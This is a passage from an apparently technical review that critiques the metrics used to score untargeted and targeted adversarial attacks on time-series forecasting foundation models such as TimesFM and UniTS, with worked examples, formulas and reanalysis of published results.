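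| Jena weather | 2.19 | 0.41 | 0.04 | 0.13 | 0.19 | 1.25 |
| Solar power | 3.03 | 1.43 | 0.06 | 0.72 | 0.63 | 1.64 |
| US births | 3.16 | 1.60 | −0.01 | 0.39 | 1.11 | 2.50 |

On all eight data sets, RED ranks TimesFM as the most vulnerable model, TabPFN-TS as the second most vulnerable and UniTS as the least, an order that looks unusually stable. But one of the top two is usually the most accurate model and the other is usually the least accurate. With the multipliers this close together, the clean error in the denominator has a much larger influence on the result.

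Zhang and colleagues published these values in May 2025 and left defences to future work. Their December 2025 revision adds adversarial fine-tuning, which trains a model further on attacked inputs so that it resists them better.

### Births in the United States

The clearest case is the forecast of US births under SimBA. The last two columns below are estimates calculated from the published figures. The first is the clean error times RED, and the second is the clean error times (1 + RED).

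| Model | Clean NMAE | RED | Added NMAE | Attacked NMAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 0.02 | 3.16 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| TabPFN-TS | 0.10 | 2.50 | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| TimeMoE | 0.04 | 1.60 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Chronos | 0.03 | 1.11 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
| Moirai | 0.03 | 0.39 | 0.01 | 0.04 |
| UniTS | 0.02 | −0.01 | 0.00 | 0.02 |

TimesFM has the highest RED, but the attack added about four times as much error to TabPFN-TS as to TimesFM, and left it with about four times the total error. A hospital planner who expected such an attack should choose TimesFM over TabPFN-TS, because TimesFM's forecasts under attack miss by about 8% of the births, while those of TabPFN-TS miss by about 10% even on clean input.

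The estimates are rough because the published clean errors have only two decimals. A clean error printed as 0.02 could be from 0.015 to 0.025, so TimesFM's attacked error could be from 0.06 to 0.10. For TabPFN-TS the range is 0.33 to 0.37. These ranges don't overlap, so rounding can't reverse the order of these two models, though it could change the order of TimesFM and TimeMoE.

Averaging is a more serious source of error. Taking the mean over the 16 budgets does no harm by itself, since the clean error is the same at every budget. The trouble starts if someone divides by the clean error separately for each forecast and averages afterwards. Suppose a model makes two forecasts with clean errors of 0.01 and 0.19. An attack raises the smaller error to 0.05 and leaves the larger one alone. The two REDs are 4 and 0, with a mean of 2, and the mean clean error is 0.10. Multiplying as above would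 give an attacked error of 0.30, but the true mean is only 0.12. In general, the true mean attacked error is

$$\overline{\mathcal{E}}_{\text{attacked}} = \bar{c}\,(1 + \bar{R}) + \text{cov}(c, R)$$

where $c$ is the clean error of each forecast, $R$ is its RED, and the bars are means. The covariance is negative if the forecasts with small clean errors have the largest REDs, which is what one would expect from the formula for RED, and the simple multiplication then overstates the attacked error.

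Some evidence suggests that Zhang and colleagues divided before averaging. They also report RED with CRPS in place of NMAE. For TimeMoE and UniTS, which output single values, the two sets of REDs are identical to two decimals on all eight data sets, although the clean errors differ a lot (UniTS has a clean NMAE of 0.05 on Jena weather and a clean CRPS of 0.21). Dividing separately for each forecast would produce identical REDs, because any difference in normalisation cancels. If the division came after averaging, the errors would have been weighted differently and identical REDs would be a strange coincidence. The REDs would also match if one set of numbers had been copied into the other table.

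So the attacked errors for births could be wrong by more than rounding allows. A distortion would still have to be large, and work mainly against TabPFN-TS, to overturn a fourfold difference, because overstatements of both models' errors would partly cancel in the comparison.

In their table of clean errors, Zhang and colleagues also report a normalised RMSE, which for Moirai and TabPFN-TS equals the NMAE on all eight data sets. An RMSE equals an MAE only when every error has the same size, which doesn't happen in real forecasts. For the other four models, the normalised RMSE is usually about a fifth higher than the NMAE. The NMAEs listed for Moirai and TabPFN-TS are therefore probably normalised RMSEs, and their true NMAEs are probably around a sixth lower. That would put TabPFN-TS's NMAE on births at about 0.08 before the attack and 0.29 after it, which is still more than three times TimesFM's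 attacked error.

### When the rankings part

The measures disagree on other data sets besides births. Under SimBA, TimesFM is worse than TabPFN-TS by RED on all eight data sets. By estimated added error, each model is worse on four. By estimated attacked error, TabPFN-TS is worse on six, and TimesFM only on cloud monitoring and electricity. If the clean errors of TabPFN-TS are a sixth too high, the six fall to four and the models tie, which still differs from the result by RED.

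It is easy to work out when this happens. Let $c_1$ and $R_1$ be the clean error and RED of the model with the higher RED, and $c_2$ and $R_2$ those of the other model. The model with the higher RED has the lower attacked error when

$$\frac{c_2}{c_1} > \frac{1 + R_1}{1 + R_2}$$

and the lower added error when $c_2/c_1 > R_1/R_2$ (for positive REDs). On births, TabPFN-TS has five times the clean error of TimesFM. The attack multiplied TimesFM's error by 4.16 and that of TabPFN-TS by 3.50, a ratio of only 1.2, so the clean errors decide the outcome. Under PGD on Jena weather, Moirai's clean error is about four times TimesFM's, but the attack multiplied TimesFM's error by 24 times as much. No plausible correction to the clean errors would rescue TimesFM there.

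RED and attacked error rank Moirai very differently on Jena weather under SimBA. Its RED of 0.13 makes it the second most robust of the six models, but its attacked error of about 0.24 is the highest, above TabPFN-TS at 0.18 and TimesFM at 0.16. Its RED is low largely because its clean error of 0.21 was already higher than the estimated attacked error of every other model. Moirai still ranks last by attacked error if the figure is corrected for the possible mix-up with RMSE.

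The reversals also occur with PGD, and on data sets where the clean error isn't very small. On the sales data set, UniTS had a higher RED than Moirai under PGD (1.46 versus 1.16) but a lower estimated attacked error (2.04 versus 2.79).

RED does not have this problem when clean errors are nearly equal. On electricity, five of the six models have a clean NMAE of 0.27 or 0.28, and ranking the models by RED under SimBA gives the same order as ranking them by estimated attacked error, apart from differences too small to resolve with the rounded figures. TimesFM and UniTS also have the same clean error, to two decimals, on births and on Jena weather. SimBA roughly quadrupled TimesFM's error on births and roughly tripled it on Jena weather but barely changed UniTS's errors, so UniTS was clearly the more robust model against this attack.

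Zhang and colleagues observe that the more accurate models in their study are often more vulnerable. TimesFM fits this pattern, but two other models do not. UniTS is nearly as accurate as TimesFM and resists SimBA best on every data set, while TabPFN-TS forecasts poorly and has the second-highest REDs. Six models are too few to establish a trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and RED is poorly suited to detecting one because it divides by the model's clean error.

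RED computed from CRPS has the same problem, because it also divides by the model's own clean error. Zhang and colleagues report that it gives largely the same ranking as RED computed from NMAE, which is reassuring about the choice of metric but doesn't address the division that both versions share.

### Model size and forecast length

Zhang and colleagues use clean error to explain some of their own results. They compared models of different sizes, allowing the attacker to change every input value by up to 0.5, and found that larger models tended to degrade more under PGD. TimesFM was an exception, as its version with 500 million parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) degraded less than the version with 200 million. They attribute this to the larger version's weak clean forecasts rather than to its size.

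Because the measure divides by clean error, accurate clean forecasts can make a large model look fragile, just as weak ones can make it look robust. Larger models often forecast better, so the measure could rise with size even where the added error stays the same. Zhang and colleagues use clean error to explain only the exception to the trend, but it could also explain the trend itself. Their SimBA results suggest that it isn't the full explanation. Clean error is the same under every attack, so a trend caused only by the denominator should also appear under SimBA, where they found no clear relation with size. Something about large models may also help an attacker who has gradients.

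They also compared short, medium and long forecasts for four models under PGD. In most cases RED was higher for short forecasts, and they suggest that long forecasts are already less accurate, which leaves less room for a relative increase. Someone who saw only the REDs might conclude that forecasting further ahead gives some protection, even if the attack added the same error to short and long forecasts. Moirai was the exception, with much greater degradation on long forecasts. Since a larger clean error would have lowered its RED, the attack must have added much more error to these forecasts.

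The input length also changed, from 128 values for short forecasts to 256 for the others, so the comparison doesn't isolate forecast length. In a separate test, Zhang and colleagues found that longer inputs made clean forecasts more accurate and attacks more damaging. When the attacker could change half of the input values, increasing their number from 128 to 512 raised the error under PGD more than sevenfold. This error was measured as NMAE under attack, which isn't divided by the clean error, so the drop in clean error can't have produced the increase.

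In both of their explanations, RED overstates the damage to models with a low clean error and understates it for models with a high one. That caution applies to the main table of untargeted results at least as much as to the tests of size and length.

### What the division corrects

The revised version of the study correctly describes its metrics as scale-invariant. Multiplying the series and the forecasts by any constant leaves RED unchanged. But NMAE already has this property, so dividing by the clean error isn't needed to correct for scale in a comparison of models on one data set.

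It doesn't remove the dependence on clean error. For a linear model with a shift of $s$ and a clean error of $c$ on every forecast, an attack away from the truth gives a RED of $s/c$, which is 3 for model C and 0.75 for model D. An attack away from the clean forecast, in a random direction, gives an average RED of

$$\max\left(0,\; \frac{s}{c} - 1\right)$$

which is 2 for C and 0 for D. The less accurate model benefits twice, because the attack adds less error to it and RED then divides that smaller amount by a larger number.

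Dividing by clean error cancels its influence only if an attack adds error in proportion to the clean error, and nothing in the design of PGD or SimBA ensures this. RED still shows how much a model's error has grown relative to its clean error, but it is a misleading way to rank models by how much an attack harms them.

Comparisons between data sets have the same difficulty. Under PGD, TimesFM has a RED of 30.28 on births and only 14.59 on cloud monitoring, although its attacked error is much larger on cloud monitoring. The estimated attacked errors are about 63% of the quantity being forecast on births and about 14 times the quantity on cloud monitoring. The clean errors on cloud monitoring already added up to 91% of the quantity, so even a very large attacked error gives a moderate ratio.

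The choice of denominator can change which classifier looks more fragile. Kroll's student thesis on attacks against time-series classifiers uses a relative accuracy drop, which divides the accuracy lost by the clean accuracy. If an attack lowers one classifier's accuracy from 95% to 85% and another's from 60% to 50%, the relative accuracy drops are 0.11 and 0.17, so the weaker classifier looks more fragile. Their error rates rise from 5% to 15% and from 40% to 50%, which gives REDs of 2 and 0.25, so the stronger classifier looks eight times as fragile when the denominator is clean error. Accuracy is a safer denominator in one respect, because it stays well away from zero for any useful classifier, whereas the error of a good model approaches zero. Forecasting has no natural counterpart to accuracy, since there is no maximum score from which to subtract the error.

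A foundation model's clean error may also be too low because the model has already seen the test data. Hyndman's *Evaluating time series foundation model claims* cites a 2025 finding by Meyer and colleagues that of 401 data sets used across 22 such models, only 6% had never appeared in any model's training data. It adds that even a series outside the training data can share shocks such as COVID with series inside it. A model will probably forecast data it has seen better than new data. Suppose its clean error would be 0.04 on new data but is 0.02 on familiar data, and an attack raises the error to 0.08 in both cases. RED is then 3 on the familiar data instead of 1. The models trained on different collections of data, so the size of this effect may vary between them, and a model could rank as more vulnerable partly because its training data included the test series.

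## Targeted attacks: choosing the target and measuring progress towards it

In a targeted attack, the reference is a sequence $z$ that the attacker chooses, and the attacker's problem is

$$\min_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, z\big)$$

Zhang and colleagues use one formula for both untargeted and targeted attacks, with a change of sign to search for the smallest loss instead of the largest.

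Govindarajulu, Amballa and colleagues (2023) point out in *Targeted Attacks on Timeseries Forecasting* that a targeted attack on a classifier steers the model to one particular wrong class, but that this definition doesn't carry over to regression. Researchers attacking an image classifier with ten classes can pick one of the nine wrong classes at random, or try all nine and report the easiest and the hardest. A forecaster has infinitely many possible targets. The easiest is its own clean forecast, which the attacker reaches without changing the input, and there is no hardest because a more distant target always exists. A result for a targeted attack on a forecaster therefore means little unless it is reported with the target and the target's distance from the clean forecast.

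### Targets built from the model's own forecast

Zhang and colleagues build each target by transforming the model's clean forecast $\hat{y}$:

$$z_t = a\,\hat{y}_t + c(t)$$

Here $a$ stretches, shrinks or flips the forecast, and $c(t)$ adds something that can change over time.

| Target | Formula | Settings tested |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | $a\,\hat{y}_t$ with $a > 0$ | $a$ = 0.5 and 2 |
| Flipping | $a\,\hat{y}_t$ with $a < 0$ | $a$ = −1 |
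| Drift | $\hat{y}_t + b\,t$ | $b$ = 0.05 and 0.1 |
| Local offset | $\hat{y}_t + d_t$ inside a window, $\hat{y}_t$ outside it | First or last quarter, first or last half |

If the clean forecast is 10, 12, 14, 16, halving it gives a target of 5, 6, 7, 8. Adding a drift of 0.5 per step gives 10.5, 13, 15.5, 18, and adding 3 to the last quarter of the forecast gives 10, 12, 14, 19. Zhang and colleagues prefer such targets because an attacker would often want a systematic change that is hard to notice, and because they can adjust how far the target is from the forecast.

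The results of scaling a forecast or flipping its sign depend on where the unit of measurement has its zero. Doubling a forecast of 10 degrees Celsius gives 20 degrees, but doubling the same forecast in kelvins gives about 293 degrees Celsius. Flipping the sign of a forecast of births in its original units gives a negative number of births, which is impossible. Such targets can still test how far an attacker can push a model, but they don't describe a plausible fraud.

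Govindarajulu and colleagues also start from the model's own output $\hat{y}$ and distinguish three goals. A directional attack moves the forecast up or down, with the target $\hat{y} + |\hat{y}|$ or $\hat{y} - |\hat{y}|$. For a positive forecast, these targets are the same as scaling with $a = 2$ and $a = 0$, so the downward target is zero at every step. An amplitude attack keeps the forecast within a threshold, for example to hide a coming peak in demand. A temporal attack does either of these, but only between two chosen times.

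An amplitude goal requires a larger change in some models' forecasts than in others'. If the threshold is 100, the attacker has to lower a forecast peak of 130 by 30. A model that forecasts a peak of 95 already meets the goal without an attack, even if it missed the peak only because it forecasts badly.

The distance to the target also affects Govindarajulu and colleagues' comparison of targeted and untargeted attacks. They attacked recurrent networks that forecast household electricity use and Google's share price, and compared the distribution of errors before and after each attack with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, which is 0 if two distributions are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. On share prices under PGD, the statistic was 0.96 for the untargeted attack, 0.68 for the upward attack and 0.04 for the amplitude attack within a time window. They conclude that targeted attacks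 are harder to detect. That may be true, but a target that changes a few high values inside one window is so close to the clean forecast that even a perfect attack towards it would leave most errors unchanged.

### Targets that are the same for every model

A researcher can give every model the same target instead of transforming each forecast. Heinrich and colleagues did this in their wind power study, using fixed patterns such as a steady rise. Shared targets suit an attacker with a specific goal, such as making a grid operator expect a surplus.

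Liu and colleagues used random noise as the target for forecasters built on language models, aiming to make an orderly series look like noise to the model. They drew each value independently from a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of the input, so models given the same input have either the same target or different draws from the same distribution. They also describe the resulting forecast as a random walk, but that is a different target. Each value of a random walk starts from the previous one, so the walk can drift far from the mean, whereas their noise stays around it.

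Noise is an awkward target for an attacker with little control over individual time steps. If the attack can't reproduce the noise's jumps from one step to the next, the forecast closest to the noise in squared distance is roughly a flat line at the noise's mean. A flat line at the recent average is often a mediocre forecast but rarely a very bad one.

Liu and colleagues scored their attack by MAE and MSE against the truth, so their results table doesn't show how close any forecast came to the target noise. The table does suggest that the forecasts stayed well short of it, because models that had all reached the noise would have about the same error on a given series. On exchange rates, the MSE after the attack ranged from 0.049 for iTransformer, a conventional neural forecaster, to 0.578 for TimeGPT, a large model trained specifically on time series. Liu and colleagues also plot how strongly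 each forecast value depends on the ones before it. This dependence broke down under attack, and measuring it is closer to testing what the attacker wanted.

The target can also be an event. *Adversarial Observations in Weather Forecasting* (2025) describes an attack that can fabricate hurricanes, heat waves and intense rainfall in the forecasts of diffusion-based weather models such as Google's GenCast. An attacker who only wants a hurricane to appear doesn't need to match a particular sequence, because many different forecasts contain one. Researchers can then count how often the event appears, which restores some of the simplicity of a classifier's success rate if everyone agrees on what counts as a hurricane.

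### Equal distance or equal harm

Building targets from each model's own forecast can make the distance between forecast and target the same for every model. If the models share common targets instead, they all have the same error when their forecasts reach those targets. When the models' clean errors differ, no choice of target generally equalises both the distance and the final error.

In this example, models C and D again have clean errors of 1 and 4. The true value is 20, C forecasts 21, and D forecasts 16. The attacker tries either to raise each forecast by 10 or to bring both to 30.

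| | Model C | Model D |
|---|---|---|
| Clean forecast | 21 | 16 |
| *Target: own forecast plus 10* | 31 | 26 |
| Distance to the target | 10 | 10 |
| Error if the attack succeeds fully | 11 | 6 |
| *Target: 30 for both* | 30 | 30 |
| Distance to the target | 9 | 14 |
| Error if the attack succeeds fully | 10 | 10 |

With the first kind of target, a successful attack does almost twice as much damage to C as to D, because D's forecast was too low and the attack pushes it past the true value. If the attacker had tried to add only 8, a completely successful attack would have moved D's forecast to 24, leaving its error at 4, the same as before.

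D has further to go than C to reach the common target. If the attacker can move either forecast by 3, he covers 33% of the distance for C but only 21% for D, so D looks more robust even though both forecasts moved equally far. If each target is instead built from the forecast being attacked, he covers 30% of the distance for both.

D isn't always further from a common target. If it had forecast 24, it would have been only 6 away, and the same attack would have covered half the distance. But suppose that a model's errors have zero mean and no correlation with the gap between the truth and the target. The average squared distance from its forecast to the target is then

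$$\mathbb{E}(\hat{y} - z)^2 = \mathbb{E}(y - z)^2 + \mathbb{E}(\hat{y} - y)^2$$

The last term is the model's clean MSE. An inaccurate model therefore starts further from the target on average, and any score that divides by the starting distance tends to make it look more robust. This advantage shrinks as the target gets further from the truth.

Targets built from each model's own forecasts seem better for comparing how easily an attacker can steer two models, because the result doesn't depend on which model's forecast started nearer the target. Using the same target for both models is better for estimating the harm from a particular fraud, because a grid operator who prepares for 30 units of power and gets 20 has the same problem whichever model produced the forecast.

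Even at equal distances, the type of target can decide which model ranks as more robust. Suppose an attacker can shift a model's forecasts for two time steps by at most 3 each, but must move model E's forecasts in the same direction and model F's in opposite directions, by equal amounts in both cases. If the target raises both forecasts by 3, the attacker can reach it against E. Against F, any shift that brings one forecast closer to the target moves the other away by the same amount, so the attacker makes no progress. If the target instead raises the first forecast by 3 and lowers the second by 3, the attacker succeeds fully against F and makes no progress against E. Testing only one of these types of target would therefore make one model look perfectly robust.

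### How RED measures progress

For a targeted attack, Zhang and colleagues replace the truth in the formula for RED with the target and reverse the subtraction:

$$\text{RED}_{\mathcal{E}} = \frac{\mathcal{E}(\hat{y}, z) - \mathcal{E}(\hat{y}', z)}{\mathcal{E}(\hat{y}, z) + \kappa} \;\approx\; 1 - \frac{\mathcal{E}(\hat{y}', z)}{\mathcal{E}(\hat{y}, z)}$$

As before, $\hat{y}'$ is the attacked forecast and $\kappa$ is a tiny constant. The denominator is the distance from the clean forecast to the target, so RED is the share of that distance the attack has removed. When the target comes from the clean forecast, the truth doesn't appear in the formula, so a model's clean error can't directly inflate or deflate its targeted RED the way it does in the untargeted version.

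NMAE divides the sum of absolute errors by the size of the reference, which here is the target. For a scaling or flipping target, the starting distance is then

$$\frac{\sum_t |\hat{y}_t - a\hat{y}_t|}{\sum_t |a\hat{y}_t|} = \frac{|a-1|}{|a|}$$

The forecast cancels, so this distance is the same for every model and every series. It is 2 for flipping ($a = -1$), 1 for halving and 0.5 for doubling.

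These distances can mislead because NMAE divides by the target, which makes halving look twice as far as doubling. A forecast of 10 has to move by 5 to reach its half and by 10 to reach its double, but NMAE divides the first distance by 5 and the second by 20, giving 1 and 0.5. RED is unaffected because the division cancels. The one exception is the downward target of Govindarajulu and colleagues, which is zero for a positive forecast, so NMAE would have to divide by zero.

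For drift, the relative starting distance depends on the model, the series and the length of the forecast, but the absolute distance is the same for all models on one series. A drift of 0.05 per step adds an average of 0.225 over 8 steps and 1.225 over 48. Whether that is a large change depends on the units of the series.

Zhang and colleagues designed RED so that a higher value always means a more effective attack. The two versions nevertheless have different scales:

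| RED | Untargeted attack | Targeted attack |
|---|---|---|
| −3 | Impossible | Distance to the target quadrupled |
| −1 | Error fell to zero | Distance doubled |
| 0 | Error unchanged | Distance unchanged |
| 0.5 | Error rose by half | Half the distance covered |
| 1 | Error doubled | Target reached |
| 30 | Error rose to 31 times its clean level | Impossible |

Unlike untargeted RED, targeted RED cannot exceed 1 and has no lower limit, so averaging the two, or comparing them to decide which kind of attack is more dangerous, makes no sense. On solar power, PGD gave TimesFM an untargeted RED of 48.79. Averaging that with a perfect targeted score of 1 gives 24.9, and if the targeted attack failed completely, the average would still be 24.4.

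Because RED has no lower bound, one very bad result can also dominate an average of targeted scores. Suppose an attack moves the forecast halfway to the target at 15 of 16 budgets, but at the last one leaves it eleven times as far from the target as it started. The mean RED is −0.16, so the attack appears never to have worked.

### Results for scaling, flipping and drift

Zhang and colleagues report the following targeted REDs, averaged over the data sets and over the same 16 budgets as in their untargeted tests.

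| Attack and model | Flip | Halve | Double | Drift 0.05 | Drift 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD: TimesFM | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.78 | 0.80 |
| PGD: TimeMoE | 0.23 | −0.13 | −0.02 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| PGD: UniTS | 0.45 | −0.76 | −0.01 | −0.17 | 0.09 |
| PGD: Moirai | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.64 |
| SimBA: TimesFM | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.59 |
| SimBA: TimeMoE | 0.42 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.54 | 0.46 |
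| SimBA: UniTS | 0.14 | −0.40 | −0.40 | −0.10 | 0.04 |
| SimBA: Moirai | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.02 | 0.29 | 0.25 |
| SimBA: Chronos | 0.06 | −0.14 | −0.16 | 0.02 | 0.06 |
| SimBA: TabPFN-TS | 0.37 | 0.69 | 0.48 | 0.48 | 0.49 |

PGD brought TimesFM's forecasts 58% to 80% of the way to these targets. Under SimBA, TimesFM scores highest on four of the five targets, and TabPFN-TS scores highest on the fifth, halving. UniTS and Chronos score lowest throughout.

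Under SimBA, TimesFM, TabPFN-TS and TimeMoE rank at the top on these scores, as they mostly did on the untargeted REDs. These scores don't divide by clean error, so the three models' forecasts do seem easier for an attacker to move. The scores don't show which model ends up with the larger error, because an attack that halves TabPFN-TS's forecast could bring it closer to the truth if the clean forecast was far too high.

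TimeMoE's scores depend heavily on the attack. SimBA did better than PGD on all five targets, and the gap is widest for halving (0.60 against −0.13). An attacker with full access to the model could also run SimBA, so the low PGD scores don't show that TimeMoE is safe from such an attacker. Zhang and colleagues suspect that gradients pass poorly through TimeMoE's gating mechanism, which sends each input to a few specialised parts of the network.

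The order of some models also changes with the target. Under SimBA, TimeMoE's forecasts are easier than TabPFN-TS's to flip or to steer towards the smaller drift, but harder to halve and slightly harder to steer towards the larger drift. These differences are mostly small and are averaged over very different data sets, so they don't prove much about either model. But because the order depends on the target, dropping one target from the list could change a close ranking.

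Against UniTS, PGD is moderately successful at flipping the forecast, makes no progress towards doubling it and clearly fails to halve it. The different starting distances may explain these uneven results. Measured against the size of the clean forecast, the flipped target starts 2 away, the doubled one 1 and the halved one 0.5. Multiplying each distance by (1 − RED) gives final distances of 1.11, 1.01 and 0.88 respectively. The attack therefore left the forecast at a distance from each target roughly equal to the size of the clean forecast, which is closer than it started for flipping, about the same for doubling and further away for halving.

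Under SimBA, however, UniTS scored −0.40 for both doubling and halving, even though the doubled target is twice as far away as the halved one. Distance therefore can't fully explain its negative scores.

### Whether local targets are harder

Scores for local offsets are much lower:

| Attack and model | Last quarter | First quarter | Last half | First half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD: TimesFM | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.47 | 0.43 |
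| PGD: TimeMoE | −3.76 | −3.85 | −1.54 | −1.70 |
| PGD: UniTS | −6.16 | −5.98 | −2.61 | −2.51 |
| PGD: Moirai | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| SimBA: TimesFM | −0.10 | −0.10 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| SimBA: TimeMoE | −0.90 | −0.94 | −0.19 | −0.04 |
| SimBA: UniTS | −5.07 | −4.61 | −2.26 | −2.04 |
| SimBA: Moirai | −0.36 | −0.32 | −0.25 | −0.16 |
| SimBA: Chronos | −0.61 | −0.65 | −0.49 | −0.40 |
| SimBA: TabPFN-TS | −1.07 | −1.06 | −0.15 | −0.35 |

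Zhang and colleagues infer that an attacker can change a forecasting model's whole forecast more easily than one segment of it. They suggest that the models lack strong constraints on the forecast's overall shape but smooth over local detail, which makes it hard to alter one part without disturbing the rest.

A local target differs from a global one in another way, however. It coincides with the clean forecast everywhere outside the window, so the total starting distance is small. Suppose that the target adds an offset $d$ to a share $q$ of the time steps. The attack covers a share $p$ of the offset inside the window and shifts the forecast by $u$ on average outside it. Then

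$$\text{RED} = p - \frac{1-q}{q}\cdot\frac{u}{d}$$

For a quarter-length window, the factor $(1-q)/q$ is 3, so an unintended shift outside the window of one third of the offset cancels a perfect result inside it. The factor is 1 for a half-length window and 0 for a target that covers the whole forecast, because none of the forecast then lies outside the window.

The published scores can be used to check how much this matters. 1 − RED is the final distance from the target divided by the starting distance. For UniTS under PGD, this ratio is about 7.2 and 7.0 for the quarter-length windows and 3.6 and 3.5 for the half-length ones. If the offset is the same size in each case, a half-length target starts twice as far away as a quarter-length one. Since its ratio is about half as large, the final distance is nearly the same for all four windows, at between 1.75 and 1.81 times the offset per time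 step.

PGD seems to have shifted UniTS's forecast by about the same amount whichever part the attacker targeted. Quarter-length windows have worse scores (−6) than half-length windows (−2.5) only because their starting distance is smaller. TimeMoE under PGD nearly follows the same pattern, with final distances between 1.19 and 1.35 times the offset.

On TimesFM, by contrast, PGD covered more than a quarter of the distance to the quarter-length targets even after subtracting the stray changes, so the attacker had real control over individual segments of its forecast.

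Zhang and colleagues' explanation may still be partly right. If a model's forecasts all move up or down together, an attacker can't approach a quarter-length target at all, because raising the whole forecast brings one step in four closer and takes the other three further away. Smoothness can therefore explain why local attacks achieve little, but it can't explain a score of −6, because the attacker could score 0 by leaving the input alone.

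A fairer test would place local and global targets at the same total distance, by making an offset that covers a quarter of the forecast four times as large as one that covers all of it. It would also report the change inside the window and the disturbance outside it separately, because a single ratio can't distinguish an attack that failed to produce the desired change from one that produced it but also disturbed the forecast outside the window. *FABLE*, which describes a localised attack on weather forecasting models, combines the two in one requirement, that an attack should produce the desired forecast at the chosen locations with minimal change elsewhere.

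### Negative scores and failed searches

A perturbation of zero is always within the budget and gives a RED of 0, so an attacker who counts the unaltered input as an attempt and keeps the best attempt can't score below 0. A negative score means that the attack either didn't keep its best attempt or minimised something other than the distance used in the score, so it isn't evidence that the model resisted the attack.

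PGD can easily end on a worse input than the best one it found. The update rule that Zhang and colleagues give does not store the best input so far, and a fixed-size step can move the forecast past the target when it is already close. For a single forecast value, moving twice the required distance gives a RED of 0, and moving three times the distance gives −1.

Govindarajulu and colleagues saw the same difficulty with the fast gradient sign method, which takes one step at the full budget. It worked about as well as PGD for small upward and downward attacks. But when the goal was to cap the share price forecast at a threshold inside a window, it pulled the forecast down instead of stopping at the threshold. They think this happened because single-step attacks are poor at reaching nearby targets.

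Their own attack, a modified version of Auto-PGD, avoids the problem. After the first step, it stores either the original input or the new one, whichever has the lower loss, and replaces it only when a later step finds a lower loss. When progress stalls, it halves the step size and returns to the stored input. Such an attack can't leave the forecast further from the target than it was at the start, as measured by the loss it minimises.

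Storing the best attempt would also prevent an effect that Zhang and colleagues call oversteering. They found that beyond a certain budget, targeted attacks stopped getting closer to the target and sometimes moved away again. A larger budget permits every perturbation that a smaller one permits, so the best possible score can't fall as the budget grows. A falling score means that the search failed to find a perturbation as good as the one it found with a smaller budget.

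SimBA's negative scores are harder to explain, because it accepts a step only if the loss improves. The search may have minimised squared error while the score used absolute error. For example, if the target adds 4 to the last step of a four-step clean forecast, the clean forecast's absolute errors are 0, 0, 0 and 4. If the attack raises every step of the forecast by 1, the errors become 1, 1, 1 and 3. The sum of squared errors falls from 16 to 12, so the search accepts the change, but the sum of absolute errors rises from 4 to 6 and RED is −0.5.

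There is a limit to how far this mismatch can lower the score. At the start, the root mean squared distance from the target is $d\sqrt{q}$ and the mean absolute distance is $qd$. If the search never lets the squared distance rise, the final mean absolute distance can't exceed $d\sqrt{q}$ either, because an MAE is never larger than the corresponding RMSE. For a constant offset, it follows that

$$\text{RED} \ge 1 - \frac{1}{\sqrt{q}}$$

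which is −1 for quarter-length windows and −0.41 for half-length ones.

Nearly all of SimBA's local scores for the other five models lie within these limits. TabPFN-TS falls just below −1 for the quarter-length windows, and Chronos reaches −0.49 for the last half. Such small departures may arise because the offset varies within the window or because a window covers slightly less than a quarter of the steps. Both models also output distributions, and if their forecasts come from random samples, an attack can accept a step that looked better only by chance.

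UniTS's scores of −5.07 to −2.04 are far below the limits, and sampling can't be the reason because UniTS outputs single values. If the offset is constant, the published rule can't produce these scores with either squared or absolute error as the loss, so either the code differed from the rule or the search used another loss. UniTS may well be hard to steer, as its low scores in the untargeted tests suggest, but its negative scores here are poor evidence of that.

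Other attacks deliberately search with a loss other than pointwise distance. *Fre-CW* (Feng, Chen and colleagues, 2025) uses a frequency-domain loss, which compares the cycles that make up two sequences instead of their values at each time step. Scoring such an attack by RED with NMAE would partly test whether the two losses agree.

The simplest way to fix a comparison is to set every negative score to 0 before averaging, since the attacker can always leave the input unchanged. This has to be done separately for each forecast and budget, so the published averages can't be corrected afterwards. A corrected score of 0 would mean that this attack found no useful perturbation, though one may still exist.

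### Targets reached at the wrong time

An attacked forecast can have nearly the shape the attacker wanted and still score badly. Suppose the clean forecast is flat at 0, the target is 0 except for a peak of 10 at the second of four time steps, and the attack produces the same peak at the third step. The clean forecast's total error against the target is 10. The attacked forecast's is 20, with 10 from the missing peak at the second step and 10 from the extra peak at the third. RED is therefore −1, although an attacker who wanted a power company to prepare for a peak that evening may be satisfied.

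*TSFAdv*, a black-box attack on long-term forecasters, replaces pointwise error with two measures of the whole trajectory, on the grounds that pointwise metrics are ambiguous. The first, dynamic time warping, stretches and compresses time to find the best match between two sequences before adding up the differences. In the example, it would match the two peaks and give a distance of zero. The second compares slopes, so it responds to a forecast that rises when it should fall.

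Dynamic time warping penalizes timing errors too little if timing is the purpose of the attack. A trader who wants a price forecast to peak on Tuesday gains nothing from a peak on Wednesday, so pointwise distance is the better measure for him. An amplitude measure would be enough for the hidden evening peak.

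## Performance, deformation and total robustness scores

An attack can fall far short of its target and still make the forecast badly wrong. Suppose a group of wind turbines is about to produce 20% of its capacity, a model forecasts 22%, and an attacker wants the forecast to be 90%. If the attack moves the forecast to 45%, it has covered only about a third of the distance, but the grid operator now expects more than twice the power that will arrive.

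For this reason, Heinrich and colleagues scored wind power forecasts under targeted attack against both the true values and the attacker's target. They then combined the two scores into one that ranges from 0 (very vulnerable) to 1 (very robust).

### Attacks with bounds

They applied the same scores to a kind of attack that lies between untargeted and targeted ones. An untargeted attacker has no control over how bad the forecast gets, and an absurd forecast is easy to spot. In a semi-targeted attack, the attacker makes the forecast as wrong as possible while keeping it between a lower bound $a_t$ and an upper bound $b_t$ at every time step:

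$$\max_{\delta \in \mathcal{S}} \; \mathcal{L}\big(f(x+\delta),\, y\big) \quad \text{subject to} \quad a_t \le f(x+\delta)_t \le b_t$$

The general definition also allows other constraints, such as a limit on the damage so that nobody notices it.

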